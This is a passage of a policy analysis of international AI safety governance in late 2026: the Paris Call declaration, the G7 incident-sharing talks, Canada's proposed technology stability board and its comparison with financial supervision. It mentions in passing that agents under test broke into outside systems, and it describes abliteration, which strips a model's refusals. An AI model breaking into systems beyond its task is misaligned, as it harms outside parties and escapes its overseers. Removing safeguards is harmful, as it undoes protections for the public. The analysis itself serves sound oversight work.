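As of early November 2026, the high-level group does not exist. The White House official pointed to President Trump's own Super Intelligence Force, which is meant to bring government and industry together to speed up innovation and the safe introduction of models. France plans to return to the talks in December, the last month of its presidency. Le Hénanff also said France would pursue the subject within Europe through its safety institute (INESIA) and the public research institute Inria. European governments could share information about incidents without American consent, but they would often lack the developer's account of what happened.

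December's talks may also have to deal with a competing idea for a new AI safety organisation. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had already discussed it with his counterparts, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

Finance officials could make progress sooner. They plan tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis and find out who would have to call whom. No results are public yet. An exercise limited to central banks and finance ministries would mainly test their existing plans for cyberattacks. If the organisers also invited a developer and a safety institute, they could find out how long news of a broken safeguard takes to get from the developer to a bank supervisor. This would cost little and would not require the US to sign a statement.

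The US takes over the G7 presidency in 2027. The ministers welcomed this in their May declaration, but there is no public record of the US government explaining what it would do with the high-level group or the talks on risk assessment. The closest thing to a preview came from OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, after the leaders met AI executives at Evian in June. He described growing support for a forum in which democratic countries would work on AI safety standards under American leadership, and he presented such standards as a path to continued access to frontier models, as Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) reports.

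Lehane's account is consistent with what the US did in October, although he does not speak for the US government and OpenAI would benefit from one set of standards in the countries where it sells its models. A government that expects to lead its own forum next year has little reason to join one designed in Paris. The other members might accept American leadership if it came with access to the models, but a forum for standards would still leave them without a way to report incidents.

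The existing channels are more likely than the French proposal to continue after the presidency changes. The Cybersecurity Working Group completed its list of ingredients for AI systems under Canada's presidency in 2025 and published it under France's in 2026. If its members and the financial experts agreed on a common incident form at working level, they could start using it in 2027 without waiting for ministers to settle the argument about a new group.

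## The Paris Call and the proposed technology stability board

On 9 November 2026, twenty days after the G7's October meeting, President Macron took much of the same agenda to a group that France had chosen. About 50 political leaders, company executives, researchers and others took part, some in Paris and some by video. They produced a declaration, the Paris Call for AI safety and security. By then Canada was promoting a more permanent body, a technology stability board modelled on the one that monitors the world's financial system. The safety institutes and the OECD already do part of what both plans describe.

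### Who signed and who stayed out

The published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil-society bodies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK but omits one company, the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The declaration was still open to new endorsements, so the three extra governments probably joined late. Sakana AI's absence may be a mistake, since there is no public record of it withdrawing.

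The companies on both lists include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Cohere. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, China and the US did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion. Germany, Italy and the EU are also missing from both lists, and the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026) noted that the EU had no official representative among the participants. The EU's absence is serious because its AI Office is the only member of the Network that can enforce rules on frontier model developers.

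Even the longer Dutch list of signatories includes only four of the Network's ten members: Canada, France, Japan and the UK. Singapore, which has organised much of the Network's joint testing, did not sign.

In November, France still gained the signatures of three other G7 governments on a text that covers incident-sharing. Its October statement had represented only the chair. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the French presidency also presented the declaration as the first to unite company commitments behind a coordinated international response. That claim is exaggerated, given the Seoul commitments of 2024, but it is new for companies and governments to sign the same text.

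### What the developers promised

The developers' promises vary in strength, as their verbs suggest. Developers "commit" to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks. They only "acknowledge" the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, including by abliteration, a technique for editing a downloaded model so that it stops refusing requests. They "recognize the importance" of monitoring new capabilities, testing their own models rigorously and protecting internal researchers who report problems.

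The commitment to outside testing is heavily hedged. Developers will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Existing practice in September allowed Anthropic to launch Mythos 5.1 without giving the UK institute early access. Anthropic could probably do the same with its next model and still claim to have kept its word.

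Developers also commit to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Many discussions of AI safety start only when a model reaches the public, but covering these earlier stages is sensible after a summer in which agents under test broke into outside systems. The developers did not agree on when to use the mechanisms, so BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* overstates the commitment when it reports that companies committed to shutting down systems that go awry. The commitment also excludes copies of a model that other people have already downloaded, since these are not "within their control". This matters for signatories such as Mistral AI that release models for download.

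Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognised the need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including harm that crosses borders. The signatories jointly committed to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. That promise could be demanding in the EU, which has binding rules, but means little in a country with no such standards.

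### Evaluation, alerts and a shared repository

The signatories agreed to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, especially cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They also agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test results, benchmarking tools and red-teaming protocols.

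The repository is the most useful new idea in the declaration. Anyone who wants to compare government tests of a model now has to look through separate blog posts and technical reports. A standard format could require each entry to state who ran the test, on which version of the model, and with which safeguards switched on. Readers of the joint British and American report on Kimi K3 could not tell which institute had done what, and a field naming the institute behind each test would have fixed that.

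However, both companies and governments will contribute findings, so the repository could place a developer's test of its own model beside an independent one. Readers would need a clear label to tell them apart. Limiting the repository to "non-sensitive" findings could also exclude the most important results. The UK institute did not publish its biology findings in 2024, and it would presumably keep similar ones out of a public repository. A reader might see only cyber results and wrongly conclude that nobody had looked at biology.

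The signatories named no host. The OECD would be a reasonable choice, because it already publishes developers' reports and sent a representative to the meeting. Listing test results beside those reports, which neither the OECD nor the Network does now, would let researchers compare the two. The institutes would still have to supply the results and explain any disagreement.

The declaration is more cautious about incidents than its headings suggest. It describes rapid alert systems as essential, but the signatories only "recognize the value" of agreeing how to classify incidents, sharing timely information on serious ones, and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". These provisions cover warnings between governments, between companies, and from companies to governments. Unlike California's narrow definition of a critical incident, they also include "precursor signals", which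 could catch a near miss before anybody is hurt. The signatories set no deadline for warnings and did not name anyone to receive them.

### The place of the Network and the Hiroshima process

The declaration names the Network, and signatories recognise that it can help make evaluation methods and results more comparable, and more accessible to countries in different regions. This describes the Network's existing work fairly well, but it is not an instruction, and four of the Network's ten members could not give it one anyway. The declaration doesn't mention national safety institutes separately. They might be among the "competent national authorities", which set or recognise the standards, or the "independent evaluators", which check models.

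The Paris Call mentions the Hiroshima process once, in a list of earlier efforts that "laid the groundwork", together with the Seoul commitments and the G7 leaders' meeting at Evian. The signatories did not say whether a developer could meet its new disclosure duty by filing a report with the OECD. If it can't, OpenAI, which already deals with four frameworks, would have to report the same risks again. The voluntary schemes have also attracted different companies. Google has filed with the OECD twice but did not sign the Paris Call, while Mistral AI signed it but had not filed with the OECD by early October.

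That list of earlier efforts also includes a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* probably describes the same appeal. On 21 September, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human supervision of the most advanced systems. France did not sign that appeal.

### Does the declaration lack teeth?

The day after the meeting, Stanciuc reported that the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a non-profit, thought the declaration lacked enforcement power. She also noted that the companies did not agree on any shared limits to risk. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that the French presidency's communiqué includes no timetable or sanctions.

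The criticism is largely right. At Seoul, the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. The Paris text has no such promise, and in this respect it is weaker. A developer could disclose a serious danger, let an outside team confirm it, build a shutdown mechanism, and still release the model without clearly breaking its Paris promises.

Sanctions were never likely, because companies can choose whether to sign the declaration. It is fairer to judge it by whether outsiders will be able to tell who has kept their promises. They could see whether a standard format and a repository exist, but could not easily judge whether a developer had supported outside testing "where appropriate". The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian version omits the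 word. Canada posted its text about an hour earlier, so it may have used an older draft.

### Canada's proposal, from September to December

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, and its AI minister, Evan Solomon, began promoting a technology stability board in September 2026 to evaluate and monitor advanced AI. Canada has published no charter, budget or list of members, so it is unclear whether the board would run its own tests or collect results from others. Running tests would require engineers, computing power and access to models, whereas a small office could collect results.

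Solomon returned to the subject on 3 December at a cybersecurity conference in Ottawa. *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports his view that something had to be set up very quickly. When reporters asked whether the board was confirmed or still theoretical, he replied, "We're working with our allies" (Global News, 2026). As of early December 2026, no government has announced that such a body exists or will exist.

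His urgency came from an apparent attack on Canadian government systems, which the government had disclosed days earlier and described as AI-enabled. It affected at least 4,600 people and organisations and some 125,000 documents in an online export control system. An international board would have done little to help the officials defending that system, who needed better defences and perhaps an early warning. At the same conference, Solomon announced $2 million for the Canadian institute to study AI-enabled attacks and ways to detect them sooner. The sum is small, but it will probably help those officials before any board does.

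### How the Financial Stability Board works

The comparison with finance has supporters outside the Canadian government. CeSIA's *The AI industry is where banking was in 2006*, a recruitment notice from the first half of 2026, opens with a 2005 speech by Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Two years before the financial crisis began, Rajan warned central bankers that financial products had become too complex for even their creators to understand fully, and that risk had moved to institutions that supervisors were not set up to watch.

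G20 leaders created the Financial Stability Board at their London summit in April 2009. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and supervisors from 24 countries and the EU, along with bodies such as the IMF and the groups that write financial standards. It has a small secretariat in Basel and works by consensus, and its charter creates no legal obligations. The board looks for weaknesses in the financial system, coordinates the standard-setters, and monitors whether members keep their commitments.

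The Financial Stability Board has no binding powers, but national authorities can enforce the standards that apply to banks on its list of the world's most important banks. The board publishes the list every year after consulting those authorities. It uses scores for how much damage each bank's failure would do, based on a method designed by the Basel Committee, which writes standards for banks. Under the committee's standards, a listed bank should hold extra capital, which is shareholders' money that can absorb losses, worth at least 1% of its risk-weighted assets. The board can't order the Royal Bank of Canada, which is on the list, to hold this capital, but Canada's bank supervisor can under Canadian law.

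Members also review each other. Experts from several countries examine how another member supervises its banks or applies a standard. They question its officials and publish a report with recommendations. The country can ignore the recommendations, but other members and investors will know if it does.

This pressure works slowly. The Basel Committee completed its main post-crisis reforms in 2017, and members later agreed to apply them from January 2023. The US and the UK, two leading financial powers that helped write the rules, both missed that date. An AI board therefore shouldn't expect recommendations alone to bring quick results.

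### Testing the comparison

A technology stability board could probably draw up a similar list of the developers whose models could do the most harm within months, since few companies train such models and governments know who they are. The next step would be to decide what those developers must do. ISO/IEC and the European standards bodies could write the requirements, and the Network could supply test methods. This part of the comparison works reasonably well, although nobody has a number for a model's safety that is comparable to a bank's capital ratio.

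The difficult part is enforcing the requirements. The AI equivalent of a bank supervisor would be able to inspect a developer, order changes and stop a release. The EU AI Office comes closest to this. Most leading developers are American, so their most important supervisor would be too, but no US federal body currently has that job.

The next requirement is legal access to information. Bank supervisors can inspect a bank's books without the bank's consent, and banks regularly file detailed figures. An AI supervisor would need a right to see unreleased models, including versions without safeguards, and the developer's incident records. Most institutes can see these only if the developer consents.

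Supervisors of large international banks also meet in "colleges". The authority in the bank's home country leads, and authorities from other countries where the bank does business attend under confidentiality agreements. The same arrangement could suit a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The US centre would lead, and the British, Canadian, Japanese and EU bodies would have agreed times to test each new model or see the results. Under this arrangement, the UK institute would have known in September when its turn would come. A college for one developer would need perhaps five members and no new world body, but the US would have to agree to it.

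Host countries also often have less bargaining power in AI than in banking. A foreign bank needs a local licence, which the host country can refuse if it thinks the bank's home supervisor is weak. This gives countries a reason to take international standards seriously. In AI, host countries are often the ones asking for access to models, so they would find it hard to threaten to keep those models out.

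Peer review is the practice that transfers best to a technology stability board. Experts from other institutes could examine how a country tests frontier models, starting with whether its institute sees them before release, has the staff to test for the main risks, and can report to someone with the power to act. Members of the Network have already checked each other's logs and marking in joint exercises, and reviewing a national institute would build on that work. Such a review would not require access to a model, a developer's permission or a treaty. Allies would particularly like a review of American testing because the US has not published its framework, but for the same reason the US would be unlikely to volunteer.

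Countries had bank supervisors long before the Basel Committee began work in the 1970s, and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates them, came more than thirty years after the committee. Canada, by contrast, is proposing a coordinating board while most countries still lack AI supervisors. The board could press governments to create them, but until governments did, it would mostly coordinate institutes that the Network already links.

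### The UN's panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies that people sometimes mention alongside these proposals. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 expert members, who assess existing research and publish an annual summary meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting for governments and others, to be held in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. A country without an institute can get a reliable account of what researchers know from the panel and can speak at the dialogue. Neither body has access to unreleased models, tests them or passes on urgent warnings, so they meet a different need from a stability board and would overlap with one only if its monitoring consisted of writing reports on published research.

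### What a new body would find already done

The table compares existing work with the functions in the Paris Call, the Canadian proposal and the financial model. "Filled" means that someone does the task regularly, even if imperfectly.

| Function | Where the idea comes from | Existing work | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect developers' accounts of their risks | Paris Call | OECD reports, system cards, documents under EU and Californian rules | Filled |
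| Agree on test methods | Paris Call | The Network's exercises and guidance, which so far say little about testing safeguards | Partly filled |
| Test frontier models independently | Paris Call, Canada | A few institutes, mostly with developers' consent | Partly filled |
| Monitor advanced AI worldwide | Canada | Institutes' own studies; the UN panel's summaries of research | Partly filled |
| Warn other governments of incidents | Paris Call | G7 channels and intelligence links, with no common form or lead | Partly filled |
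| Keep one public repository of test results | Paris Call | Separate publications by institutes and developers | Empty |
| Review how each country oversees AI | Financial Stability Board | None on public record | Empty |

Filling the two empty rows, the repository and peer review, would take modest administrative work. A repository needs a host and a format, and peer review needs a few experts and governments willing to be examined. The partly filled rows, independent testing and incident warnings, are harder to complete because they mainly lack access and authority. A new board would have neither unless its members granted them.

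### A new board, a stronger Network or national control

Canada is the main advocate of a new body, and France has proposed a similar high-level group to the G7. Their best argument is that such a body would have more authority than the Network, whose coordinator can't press members to do anything. Ministers can, and senior officials might persuade a developer to withdraw a dangerous model when test engineers could not. A board could also admit countries that have supervisors but no seat in the Network. The argument that a board would allow faster responses is weaker, since a body with no agreed members or tasks is unlikely to be ready for the next attack.

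Japan and the UK have put more emphasis on technical cooperation through existing bodies. After the Paris meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, argued for more exchanges between countries on assessing risk and pointed to the Japanese institute's expertise, Libnanews reports. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of the UK institute. Neither has called for the Network to replace Canada's board, but their approach fits the academic case Roberts and colleagues made in 2024 for strengthening existing institutions. The Network already has the specialists and a record of finding errors in its members' tests. However, it has little influence over governments, and it might lose some of its technical character if it gained more.

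The US government seems to prefer national control, judging by its objection to the French plan for a G7 group and its reported policy of testing new models first. Critics sometimes understate the advantages of this approach. American agencies are close to most of the developers, can protect secrets, and answer to voters if they fail. A single national authority can also decide faster than a committee of allies. But an Italian bank that suffers an attack has no say in American testing, and the Italian government can't evaluate tests it hasn't seen. Takaichi's position is partly compatible with the American one, because she also stressed that countries could monitor models in different ways.

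The history of the Financial Stability Board supports the Network's case more than Canada's rhetoric does. In April 2009, G20 leaders could act within months of the worst of the financial crisis because they were expanding an existing body, the Financial Stability Forum, which the G7 had set up in 1999. They gave it more members, a broader mandate and a stronger institutional footing. Governments that need to act quickly could do the same with the Network by adding a small secretariat, peer reviews and a separate committee of senior officials for incidents. Canada could reasonably call the result a technology stability board. The engineers would keep comparing tests, while the officials would deal with developers and with each other.

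### The meetings of 2027

The UK holds the G20 presidency in 2027, and Libnanews reports that Burnham wants AI at the forefront of the G20's discussions and hopes to advance international standards. The G20 would be a natural place to propose the board because it created the Financial Stability Board and includes the US and China. But those two governments would have to agree to the proposal, and neither signed the much softer text in Paris.

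Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva in June 2027, in the series that began at Bletchley. The summit has no power to create a supervisor, but governments could use it to publish a first version of the repository or name a host for it. It will take place seven months after the Paris meeting, which is enough time to see whether the companies and governments that agreed to publish their findings in a common format have done so.
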